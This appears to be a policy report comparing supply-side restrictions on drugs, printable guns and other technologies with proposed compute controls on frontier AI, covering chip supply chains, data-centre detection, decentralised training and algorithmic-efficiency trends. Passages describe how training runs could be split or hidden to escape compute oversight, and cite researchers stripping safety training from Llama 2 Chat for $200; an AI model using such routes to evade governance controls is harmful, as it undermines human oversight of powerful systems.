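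The price of methamphetamine rose from $30 to $100 a gram, and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. If those are prices for the drug as sold, a user who paid $100 for a gram at 20% purity paid about 15 times as much as before for the same amount of methamphetamine. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, admissions for treatment by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people arrested by 55%. There was no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

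The price returned to its original level within four months. Purity, admissions and drug arrests took longer but were close to their earlier levels within 18 months. Dobkin and Nicosia attribute the success to the small number of suppliers, and doubt that governments could repeat it with cocaine or heroin, whose supply is less concentrated. The recovery suggests that a control point works only until someone else can take over the supply. New sellers of a chemical can appear much faster than anyone can build a new enrichment plant.

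American states later restricted cold medicines that people could turn into methamphetamine. The laws took effect at different times, so Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, could compare states that already had them with states that did not. They estimated that the laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%, but found no evidence that people used less of the drug.

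Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker reached a similar conclusion about rules that required a prescription for these medicines. They used data from other states to estimate what would have happened without the rule, then compared that with what did happen. Small laboratories became less common but the price didn't change, and they suggest that production may have moved out of the state.

Czech producers also worked mostly on a small scale before the country regulated precursors. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found no change in the overall number of arrests afterwards, but more involvement by organised crime and foreign nationals. These laws made small-scale production harder, but the drug remained available because larger producers could replace home laboratories. Restricting home production still has value because these laboratories can burn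 or poison people who live near them, but it did little to reduce drug use.

### Printable guns

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by the law student Cody Wilson, published files for 3D-printing a pistol. Within days the State Department told the group to take them down, under the same arms export rules that had covered PGP. By then people had reportedly downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and copies were on the Pirate Bay.

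The government settled with Defense Distributed in 2018, but several states sued to keep the files offline, and Judge Robert Lasnik blocked the group from posting them. Wilson responded by selling the files to American customers by mail for whatever they chose to pay. Reason reports that some of the sites offering the files appeared in the court's records, and that supporters had set up others to get around the restrictions.

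Lasnik had argued that posting the files could still do harm even if a determined person could find them elsewhere. This is a reasonable claim about casual users, who wouldn't go looking for another copy, though Reason calls it incoherent. The order did not affect the copies already in circulation.

Someone also has to make a gun from the file. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) reports in *Privately Made Firearms* that when police first began to find home-made guns at crime scenes, the guns were typically pistols built from commercial kits. Printed guns became more common later. Kits were physical products from identifiable companies, so the government could regulate them even though it could not control the files.

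### The rule on part kits

Before 2022 many companies sold gun kits with an unfinished frame, the part that normally carries the serial number. Because the frame was unfinished, sellers treated the kit as parts rather than a gun. Buyers didn't need a background check, and the finished weapons, known as "ghost guns", had no serial number for police to trace.

An ATF rule that took effect on 24 August 2022 treats a kit as a firearm if the buyer can readily turn it into one. The seller needs a federal licence and must check buyers, keep records and put serial numbers on the parts.

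Opponents argued that the Gun Control Act of 1968 did not cover such kits. In March 2025 the Supreme Court rejected that argument, seven to two, in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion found that the Act covers at least some kits (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok*, 2025). Kits that take extra expertise or special tools to assemble may still fall outside the rule (Network for Public Health Law, *Bondi v. VanDerStok*).

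The Court did not decide whether the rule was constitutional. In August 2026 Judge Reed O'Connor of Texas ruled it unconstitutional in a case Defense Distributed helped to bring. He also found the rule too vague about when, in his words, "a hunk of metal or plastic" becomes a gun part, as Clements (2026) reports in *Federal judge strikes down Biden-era ‘ghost gun’ restrictions*. According to The Daily Record's *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, judge rules* (2026), his order protects only Defense Distributed and, for some of its products, members of a gun rights group, so other sellers still have to follow the rule.

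### Recoveries before and after the rule

Police send ATF details of the guns they recover. ATF's count of home-made weapons includes conversion devices, small parts that turn a semi-automatic gun into a machine gun. These were illegal without a licence before the kit rule, so the last column subtracts them to give a better guide to the rule's effect.

| Year | All home-made guns and devices | Conversion devices | Remainder |
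|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5,926 | 658 | 5,268 |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 148 | 8,356 |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 1,542 | 17,731 |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 2,924 | 24,308 |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 5,816 | 21,674 |

The total hardly changed in 2023, the first full year under the rule. Excluding conversion devices, it fell by about 11%, after rising by 37% the year before. The drop may be smaller, because a separate breakdown by type in ATF's report implies fewer conversion devices.

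The number of guns people made at home may have fallen further than the number police reported, because police were getting better at recognising these guns, which pushed the count up, and guns made before the rule will keep turning up for years. A general decline in gun recoveries doesn't seem to explain the fall. *How New ATF Firearms Trace Data Helps Tell A Story* (Asher, 2026) suggests that the total number of guns ATF traced started to decline only in 2024. But at least 17 states had passed their own laws by the time of ATF's report, and there was no unaffected country or state for comparison, so the fall can't be credited to the federal rule alone.

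Later figures are local. *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak* (Kriegstein, 2026) reports that New York police seized 304 ghost guns between January and 10 August 2024. In the same period, they seized 168 in 2025 and 199 in 2026. The police credited enforcement, lawsuits against sellers and laws against shipping the guns into the city, but said they were still finding more printed guns. In metro Atlanta, federal agents warned that the number of ghost guns was growing (95.5 WSB, *Federal agents warn of growing number of ghost guns in metro Atlanta*, 2026).

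Even at their peak, home-made guns were a small part of the gun crime problem. They made up about 4% of the crime guns that ATF traced from 2017 to 2023, according to *The Supply Side of Violence*, by the gun control group Everytown. Most people who want an illegal gun can get an ordinary one, which limits both the harm that files for printing guns add and the benefit of restricting those files.

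One person with a printer can also supply buyers who have neither the machine nor the skill. Among 299 trafficking investigations involving home-made guns in which ATF identified how the guns were sold, about 63% involved unlicensed manufacture and 64% unlicensed dealing. Such sales spread the guns further, but they also give the police fewer people to find. Manhattan's district attorney has tried to put the control on the printers by asking a Chinese manufacturer to install software that blocks gun printing.

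### Seven technologies compared

In the table, "copying cost" is what a new holder pays, and "number of actors" is how many actors a restriction has to reach.

| Technology | What must be copied | Copying cost | Number of actors | Remaining control point | What the restriction achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Fissile material, or a plant to make it | Hundreds of millions of dollars for a plant | Dozens of states and their suppliers | Material, enrichment equipment | Nine nuclear powers after eight decades; Khan's network helped some states around it |
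| Methamphetamine | Precursor chemicals | Low if supplies are available | Two main suppliers in 1995, many small producers later | Chemical and medicine sellers | Price effect lasted four months; later laws cut small laboratories but not use |
| Home-made guns | A kit, or a file and a printer | Hundreds of dollars; the file is free | Kit sellers and an unknown number of home makers | Kit sellers, perhaps printer makers | Recoveries levelled off in 2023; the files stayed available |
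| Encryption | Software | Close to zero | Millions of users, a few large software firms | Browser, phone and operating system makers | Several years of weaker mass-market products; determined users got strong ones |
| File sharing | Songs, films and the software to share them | Close to zero | Tens of millions of users | Popular websites, some internet providers | Temporary falls in copying; some gains in sales |
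| Consumer drones | An aircraft made from common parts | Hundreds of dollars | Hundreds of thousands of owners, one dominant maker | Manufacturers, importers, part suppliers | Partial registration; effect on harmful flights unknown |
| Gene editing | DNA, materials and laboratory skill | $150 for a hobby kit, far more for a laboratory | Thousands of laboratories, far fewer DNA suppliers | DNA suppliers, synthesiser makers | Patchy screening; lack of skill still stopped most beginners |

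The restriction on nuclear weapons lasted longest, and these weapons were the most expensive technology to copy. But the restriction also had to reach fewer actors than most of the others, and governments worked much harder to enforce it than to enforce drone registration. Seven cases are too few to work out how much each difference contributed.

Methamphetamine helps to separate the effect of having few suppliers from the effect of high replacement costs. In 1995 the drug's precursors came from very few suppliers but were not expensive to replace, and the market recovered quickly. A concentrated supply therefore seems to give a government only a short advantage unless new suppliers must spend a lot to enter the market.

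Of the three cases, home-made guns come closest to a comparison in which the product stays the same and only the method of copying changes. A buyer can start from a kit, which a company has to ship, or from a file. In New York, total seizures fell from their peak after the city and others acted against sellers, while printed guns kept increasing. The theory of cheap copying predicts this pattern, but the police gave no separate count of printed guns, and printers were also becoming cheaper and better.

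### How famous cases tilt the comparison

Most of these cases are well known because something dramatic happened. When Reason predicted that restrictions on gun files would fail, it drew comparisons with PGP, Napster, the Pirate Bay and *Le Grand Secret*, a book about President Mitterrand's health that spread online after France banned it. All four are famous because they escaped control, so they can't show how often restrictions on copyable things fail.

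Some controls on copying get little attention because they work well enough. For instance, many colour photocopiers will not copy banknotes, which probably stops most casual counterfeiters. Leaving out such cases exaggerates how much cheap copying determines whether a restriction fails.

Nuclear weapons are the best-known example of a successful restriction, but that success depended on more than scarce material. Making the weapons also requires huge plants, and the danger was extreme enough to persuade rival governments to cooperate. Controlling a scarce input without those other advantages may give much less protection, as controls on drug precursor suppliers did.

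Governments also rarely restrict a technology that nobody wants, and they often act only after a technology has begun to spread, so restrictions tend to face strong demand and many existing holders. A fairer study would track every item that a government added to a control list in a given year and measure how long each took to spread. Even that would undercount successful evasion, because police count a home-made gun only when they find it.

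## Supply-chain evidence: why training frontier AI is hard to hide or copy

When the DEA shut down two suppliers of methamphetamine precursors, others replaced them within months. Nobody could replace the leading makers of advanced AI chips that quickly. Partly for this reason, Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can control AI more easily through compute than through data, algorithms or researchers. They attribute four properties to compute:

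- **Detectable:** a frontier training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity.
- **Excludable:** whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it.
- **Quantifiable:** inspectors can count chips and look up how fast each one works.
- **Concentrated in supply:** at several stages of production, one to three companies do most of the work.

Several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in how governments regulate AI. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the paper, call suspicion about this "healthy". But most of the paper's claims concern factories, chips and buildings, so other people can check them.

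### Who makes the chips

Chipmakers use lithography machines to project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which the machine makes by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. Sastry and colleagues name the Dutch company ASML as the only manufacturer of EUV machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. The Taiwanese company TSMC uses EUV machines to make most of the world's advanced AI chips. In 2020, TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced manufacturing processes, and Samsung had the rest. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of it.

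Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics chips at over 90%. Its share is lower when other kinds of AI processor are counted, such as those Google and Amazon design. Voronoi's *Ranked* gives Nvidia 65.5% of the AI computing capacity that five large designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, with 22% for Google and the rest split among AMD, Amazon and Huawei. Counting only Nvidia and AMD, Nvidia's share was 93%. Every designer on the list except Huawei relies on TSMC, and those four shipped 97% of the capacity.

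Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that manufacturers might make high-end chips without EUV machines, though much less efficiently. Huawei is the closest test of this, because its Chinese suppliers have no EUV machines. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in its *AI data centers* database that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This figure doesn't measure how far behind Huawei's chips are, because a site's size also depends on its owner's budget, but it does show that Huawei can fill a large data centre without Nvidia's chips.

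### What outsiders can see

Epoch AI (2026) estimated that the largest AI data centre in November 2026 was the one Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, where the computers could draw about 1,037 megawatts (MW). The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Colossus 2 came second at 946 MW, followed by OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

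Epoch AI's *Data Centers* instead ranks Colossus 2 first, at 1,246 MW. The site may have grown between the two estimates, or Epoch may have revised its figures. The estimates differ by almost a third, which suggests that outsiders can find a site of this size more easily than they can measure its power capacity.

According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI first learns of data centres from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, then examines satellite images, building permits and company disclosures. Finding a site that its owner has announced is an easy test of detection. Sastry and colleagues concede that a government or company could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant.

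A photograph also can't show what the computers are doing, and most large data centres do ordinary computing. The data centre's operator can learn more about what they are doing without reading customers' data. Heim and colleagues point out, for example, that serving a model to customers requires constant internet traffic, while training mostly uses data stored on site.

AI chips are easier to count than their use is to monitor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* used sources such as earnings reports to estimate that the world's total AI computing capacity was the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so a register of AI chips would leave most other electronics unaffected.

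### One training run in chips, money and megawatts

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the scale of the largest models of 2025. Each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, but achieves only 40% of that speed because it spends much of its time waiting for data.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Useful work per chip | 10^15 × 0.4 | 4 × 10^14 operations a second |
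| Total chip time | 5 × 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) | 1.25 × 10^12 seconds, or 347 million hours |
| Chips needed to finish in 100 days | 347 million ÷ 2,400 hours | About 145,000 |
| Electric power | 145,000 × 1.275 kilowatts | About 185 MW |
| Rent | 347 million × $5.60 an hour | About $1.9 billion |

The power figure is based on 10.2 kilowatts for a system of eight H100s and excludes cooling and the network between systems. The rental price is one Sastry and colleagues used in 2024. They estimated that a 10^26 FLOP run would cost at least $100 million, but the calculation in their footnote is for a run one-fifth that size. Their assumptions imply a cost of more than $500 million for the 10^26 FLOP run.

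Newer chips reduce the totals. By mid-2026, eight of Nvidia's B200 chips rented for about $50 an hour, according to *Orion-100B*, a company blog post by Cruz. Each does more than twice the work of an H100, which brings the rent down to roughly $1 billion. *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reports that Nvidia trained a model on its later GB300s at 1,060 trillion operations a second per chip. At that speed, about 55,000 chips could finish the run in 100 days. Part of the gain may come from using less precise numbers, and each GB300 draws more power than an H100.

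A developer who doesn't want a cloud company to know about the run would have to buy the equipment. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) suggests that a gigawatt-scale site would cost about $30 billion. At that rate, 185 MW would cost around $5.5 billion.

Anyone with PGP's source code could turn it into a working program on a home computer. Publishing all the code and data behind a frontier model would save the next developer a great deal of research, but the developer would still need the 347 million chip-hours.

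The run is less conspicuous relative to the total supply of chips. Its 145,000 chips are about 1% of the stock that Epoch AI estimated in early 2026, so that stock could in principle support a hundred such runs at once. An inspector who found a cluster of this size would still need to find out what its owner was using it for.

### How to split a training run

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that spread a training run over several of their own data centres from communities that train a model over the internet. Splitting a run among a company's own sites does little to hide it. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, each of which would use about as much power as San Diego.

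Training over the internet could hide much more, but slow connections make it difficult. In ordinary training, many chips process different parts of a batch of text and combine the results to update the weights. The chips exchange updates several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Epoch AI calculated that over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second, each update to a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, would take about eight days. The whole training run would take about 5,000 years.

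Developers have found ways to send much less. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a model with 72 billion weights that they trained as follows:

1. Each participant trains a full copy of the model alone for 30 steps, which takes about 20 minutes.
2. The participant's computer calculates how much each weight has changed and divides the changes into blocks of 4,096.
3. It sends only the 64 largest changes in each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. It saves most of what it leaves out and adds it to the next round.
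4. Everyone downloads the selected changes, averages them and starts the next round from the same weights.

A block shrank from 131,072 bits to 896, a 146-fold reduction. Each exchange took about 70 seconds, so the chips were working nearly 95% of the time. Anyone with the equipment could join, so a validator tested whether contributions improved the model and rejected poor ones. On standard tests, the trained model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre and released in 2023.

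Under this method, every participant needs enough memory for the whole model. *Agora* (2026) describes a training run in which each participant held only one section of the model, so people could join with consumer gaming graphics cards. About 330 machines trained the model, Pluralis-8B, over 40 days, at 63% of the efficiency of a comparable run on H100s in a data centre.

The table gives the estimated size of four internet runs, based on a common rule of thumb that training takes six operations per weight for each token, or piece of a word, in the training text.

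| Run | Weights | Tokens | Estimated FLOP | Times smaller than the 145,000-chip run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 8,300 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1,100 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 19,000 |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 760,000 |

Lidin and colleagues describe Covenant-72B as the largest training run conducted over the internet, by both compute and model size. Orion-100B has more weights, but its developer stopped training it after about two days to save money. Covenant-72B combined the work of at most 20 participants at a time, each with eight or more B200 GPUs. Cruz, whose company is developing a rival method, objects that joining costs $50 an hour, which hardly anyone can afford.

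### How far internet training could grow

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier models. The compute used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, and the compute used in frontier runs about fivefold. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

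Epoch doubts that this will happen this decade. It expects engineers to solve most of the communication problems, but thinks organisers will struggle to assemble enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, a project in which volunteers simulated proteins, had enough computing power for a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, one twenty-fifth of the 145,000-chip run. Bitcoin's network uses about $30 billion worth of equipment, and the same amount of money would buy enough AI hardware for a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. But Bitcoin pays its participants, and someone would have to pay the participants in a training network too.

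From these comparisons, Epoch concludes that internet runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger, and that their current growth could last three to six years. That estimate seems too long, because at 20-fold growth a year they would reach even the 5,000-fold limit in under three years. If frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would by then be about a hundred times larger than they are now, so internet training would still be behind.

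Splitting a training run among many participants also wastes compute. Epoch estimates, extrapolating from small tests, that a run spread across 10,000 locations might need six times as many operations as one in a single data centre to get the same result.

### What a split run does to detection

A developer could put the 145,000 advanced chips in 145 server rooms of 1,000 chips each. Each room would need about 1.3 MW before cooling, and nobody would pick it out on a satellite image. But the developer would still have to buy or rent all the chips, and the suppliers would have records.

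Using consumer graphics cards would avoid those records, because so many people buy them for games. But if each machine did as much work as the average participant in Pluralis-8B, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 2.6 million machines for 100 days. The true number could be lower, since people joined and left that project throughout, but an organiser could hardly recruit anything like that many strangers in secret.

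A training run spread across the internet may be harder to stop than to find. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their updates through online storage from Cloudflare, an American company, and a court could order it to close their accounts. Napster's central index was a similar weakness, but Covenant-72B's organisers could move to another storage supplier. In Pluralis-8B, no participant ever held all the weights, and shutting down one machine would not have ended the run.

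For now, training over the internet mainly raises the size of model that developers can train while avoiding controls on large data centres. Covenant-72B needed only about 160 chips at a time, so its organisers could have put them all in one building without attracting attention.

### Post-training and small specialised models

Developers can change an existing model for much less than it cost to train. Post-training, the work they do after a model's main training, starts from weights that already contain most of what the model has learned. Lidin and colleagues turned Covenant-72B into a chatbot with 14.8 billion tokens, just over 1% of the number used in its main training. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who used one graphics chip and $200 to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat.

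Some post-training, such as reinforcement learning, uses much more compute. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the answers, and training adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over the internet than the main training because separate computers can generate the attempts with slightly outdated copies of the model. Epoch AI reports that the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way to improve a model with 32 billion weights.

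A model built for one task may need little compute from the start. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. At the speed per chip assumed for the 145,000-chip run, 29 chips could perform that many operations in 100 days. Monitoring large data centres would not reveal a dangerous biological model trained with so little compute. As compute requirements fall, small clusters will be able to train more capable models.

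### Privacy and abuse of power

To catch small training runs, a government would have to monitor ordinary computers. Sastry and colleagues oppose this and want to exclude consumer hardware from the controls. People use computers for almost everything, so monitoring could expose private activities. Companies' trade secrets could also leak from a regulator's records.

The paper also considers stronger measures, such as chips that stop working unless a regulator renews their licence. It warns that attackers could take over this mechanism and use it to disable important computers. Centralised control over compute could also help a government suppress dissent or large companies bend the rules in their favour, and Heim and colleagues write in their summary that "some things are better ungoverned".

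They propose limits on the controls to reduce these dangers. Cloud companies would verify the identities of only those customers who buy very large amounts of compute, courts could review the regulator's decisions, and governments would update the rules as technology changed. These limits would protect most people's privacy, but excluding consumer hardware would also leave projects like Pluralis-8B outside the rules.

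### Producing a model and using one

The four properties of compute offer much less protection once someone has the weights of a trained model, because running a copy takes few chips. Sastry and colleagues give this as one reason to regulate development as well as use.

Serving a model to many customers still takes thousands of chips in data centres. Controls on compute could therefore reach a company that openly sold access to a stolen model, but would probably miss a small group using it in private. The supply-chain evidence supports the claim that few organisations can produce a new frontier model, but gives little reason to think governments could stop people from using an existing one.

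## Trend measurements: how fast the compute for a given AI capability falls

A developer who wants to match the 145,000-chip training run a few years from now will need far fewer chips, because researchers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a developer needs less compute to reach a given level of AI performance. Researchers measure it by comparing how much compute models from different years took to reach the same performance.

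OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, with about as much compute as it had used for GPT-3 five years earlier, but the newer model does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates from how MMLU scores rise with compute that the compute needed for a given score fell two- to fivefold a year. Some of that gain came from better training data, so calling it "algorithmic" efficiency is slightly misleading.

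### Estimates from existing models

The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), is that the compute needed to predict the next word in a text with a given error halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is close to a threefold fall each year. The 95% interval is 5 to 14 months, or a 5.3-fold to a 1.8-fold yearly fall. The estimate is based on how well about 231 language models predicted standard collections of text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted these results to an equation in which a model's error falls as it gets more weights and training text, and in which each passing year has the same effect as multiplying both by a constant.

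The equation assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any moment, but those with the most compute may also have the best methods, which would make the effects of compute and methods hard to separate. Several Epoch AI researchers worked on the estimate, and Epoch AI now gives a much wider interval based on updated data, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

Newer models outgrow old tests, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. They assumed that

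C = k log F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they used three families of Llama models. Meta had trained the models within each family by the same recipe at different sizes, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

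That result depends heavily on which Llama family k comes from. The estimated yearly fall is fourfold using Llama 2 and twentyfold using Llama 3.1. When extra compute seems to help less, better methods must account for more of the progress in the equation. Across the three families, the plausible range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to more powerful AI, estimated how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing AI capability falls. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several capability levels, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. On the median line, compute falls 16-fold a year. An average that gives more weight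 to the lines the author trusted most puts the fall at 60-fold a year. The author forecast a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

Trend lines fitted to so few models can be badly wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate held for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. Epoch AI treats such results as outliers, but every trend line in the MIRI analysis is also fitted to few models.

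### Gains that grow with scale

All these estimates assume that a better method is equally useful to small and large developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most innovations saved less than half the compute. Together, the innovations saved less compute than multiplying their separate effects would suggest.

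The exception was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. An LSTM processes text one word at a time and carries a summary forward, while a transformer can compare all the words in a passage directly. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this widening gap to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for notable models of 2023, and got a 352-fold reduction in compute.

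Another gain that grew with scale came from changing how developers divided compute between model size and training text. Following a 2020 paper, they had been building models with too many weights for the amount of text. A 2022 paper on the Chinchilla model found that they should increase both in equal proportion. At the 2023 scale, this change reduced the compute needed by another factor of 3.7. Including smaller improvements, the total reduction since 2012 was about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. At very small scales, it was under 100-fold, or at most about 1.5-fold a year.

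The 352-fold figure is extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude, and a slightly different slope for the LSTM would change it greatly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) nevertheless says that progress has been conclusively shown to be greater at large scales. That seems too strong for experiments on models with at most 29 million weights, although the direction of the effect is plausible.

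| Estimate | Models covered | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023, main training only | About 3× | 1.8–5.3×, later widened to 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Leading models, excluding distilled ones | About 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI, 2025 | 2023–2025, catching up | 16× or 60× | 2–200× for the following year |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1× at large scale, under 1.5× at small scale | Sensitive to the LSTM's slope |

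The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. The threefold figure leaves out post-training, and its data ends before the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning models brought as much improvement as a tenfold increase in compute for the main training, although they also cost more to run. Recent models may also be better prepared for popular benchmarks than for real work, which would make the newer estimates too high.

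Another difference is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, which someone must do before a latecomer can distill it. Fast catch-up is therefore weak evidence that a developer working alone could reach the same capability with as little compute.

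Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess that the compute needed for a given AI capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and acknowledges that this guess could easily change. The catch-up rate matters most for a restriction on spread, but it has the least data behind it.

### How quickly a large run becomes a small one

Suppose a capability takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP today. If the compute it needs falls by a factor of g each year, it will take 10^24 FLOP, one five-hundredth as much, after ln(500)/ln(g) years.

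The computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips has also grown, doubling about every two years between 2006 and 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). The last column assumes that this trend continues.

| Yearly fall in compute | Years until the capability takes 10^24 FLOP | Years until it costs one five-hundredth as much |
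|---|---|---|
| 3× | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| 6× | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| 16× | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 60× | 1.5 | 1.4 |

A run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 290 H100-class chips for 100 days. Renting them at $5.60 per chip-hour would cost about $3.9 million, compared with $1.9 billion for the 145,000-chip run. Thousands of organisations could afford that, and the run would use only about twice as much compute as Covenant-72B, which was trained over the internet.

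The calculation assumes that the rate stays constant and that everyone can use the new methods. If a method helps more at 5 × 10^26 FLOP than at 10^24, the smaller developer gets less than its full benefit, and the required compute takes longer to fall. But the very low rate that Gundlach and colleagues found at small scales doesn't apply here, because 10^24 FLOP is almost 80 times as much compute as their 2023 benchmark. The 60-fold row should count least because it depends on subjective weights and a short period in which reasoning models arrived.

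### Latecomers and leaders

Greater efficiency helps large developers too. Pilz and colleagues describe an access effect, in which an existing capability gets cheaper, and a performance effect, in which a fixed budget buys better performance. They imagine a large AI company, a smaller company and an individual, each with a constant budget. The large company reaches a new capability first. The smaller company can afford it a few years later, and eventually so can the individual, but by then the large company has reached more advanced capabilities.

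If the leader has 100 times as much compute as a follower and both use the same methods, the follower is ln(100)/ln(g) years behind, where g is the factor by which efficiency improves each year. That is 4.2 years at 3× a year, two years at 10× and just over one year at 60×. By the same formula, a restriction that cuts a rival's compute to a tenth sets it back by roughly 2.1 years if efficiency improves threefold a year, but by only about seven months at 60-fold.

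Real leaders have gained further advantages by increasing their spending faster than others and by largely ending publication of their methods, which now spread mainly through leaks, job changes and independent discovery. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect dangerous capabilities to appear first among a few large developers, whom governments can oversee. They expect these capabilities to spread later, so they want large developers to report them early enough for others to prepare defences.

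The model predicts a different outcome once extra performance stops being useful. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leaders have almost nothing left to gain and anyone can catch up. If a harmful capability has such a ceiling, the leaders' better models may not protect against it.

Three of the researchers behind the LSTM experiments, Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson, think something similar will happen to language models in general. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), they argue that returns to compute diminish so strongly that developers with small budgets will approach the leaders' performance, even if the leaders' budgets grow much faster.

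The argument assumes that the avoidable part of a model's prediction error is proportional to F^(−0.1), where F is compute multiplied by efficiency, which is close to what experiments on small transformers have found. A developer with 100 times its rival's compute then has 63% of the rival's avoidable error. If the rival's avoidable error is 1, the gap is 0.37. After both become a thousand times more efficient, the rival's avoidable error is about 0.5 and the gap is about 0.19, so the leader's advantage in accuracy has halved even though it is still just as many years ahead.

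A smaller lead in prediction error may not mean a smaller lead in practice, because even a tiny improvement in average prediction might decide whether a model can finish a long task without a serious mistake. On the 2025 capability scale of Ho and colleagues, capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, so a hundredfold advantage in compute adds 0.77 points at any level, or about 1.4 years of progress at the frontier. *Meek Models* also assumes that developers keep training models to predict text from an unchanging mix of sources, which describes reinforcement learning poorly.

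For restrictions, the disagreement matters most when the danger depends on being ahead, as in a contest between military systems. If *Meek Models* is right, limiting a rival's compute eventually brings little advantage. If a fixed level of capability is enough to do harm, such as the ability to help a novice make a virus, both accounts predict that latecomers will reach that level.

### Frontier performance on a gaming card

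The price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score has also fallen, by a factor of five to ten a year according to *The Price of Progress* (2025). The paper attributes the fall to market forces and cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms.

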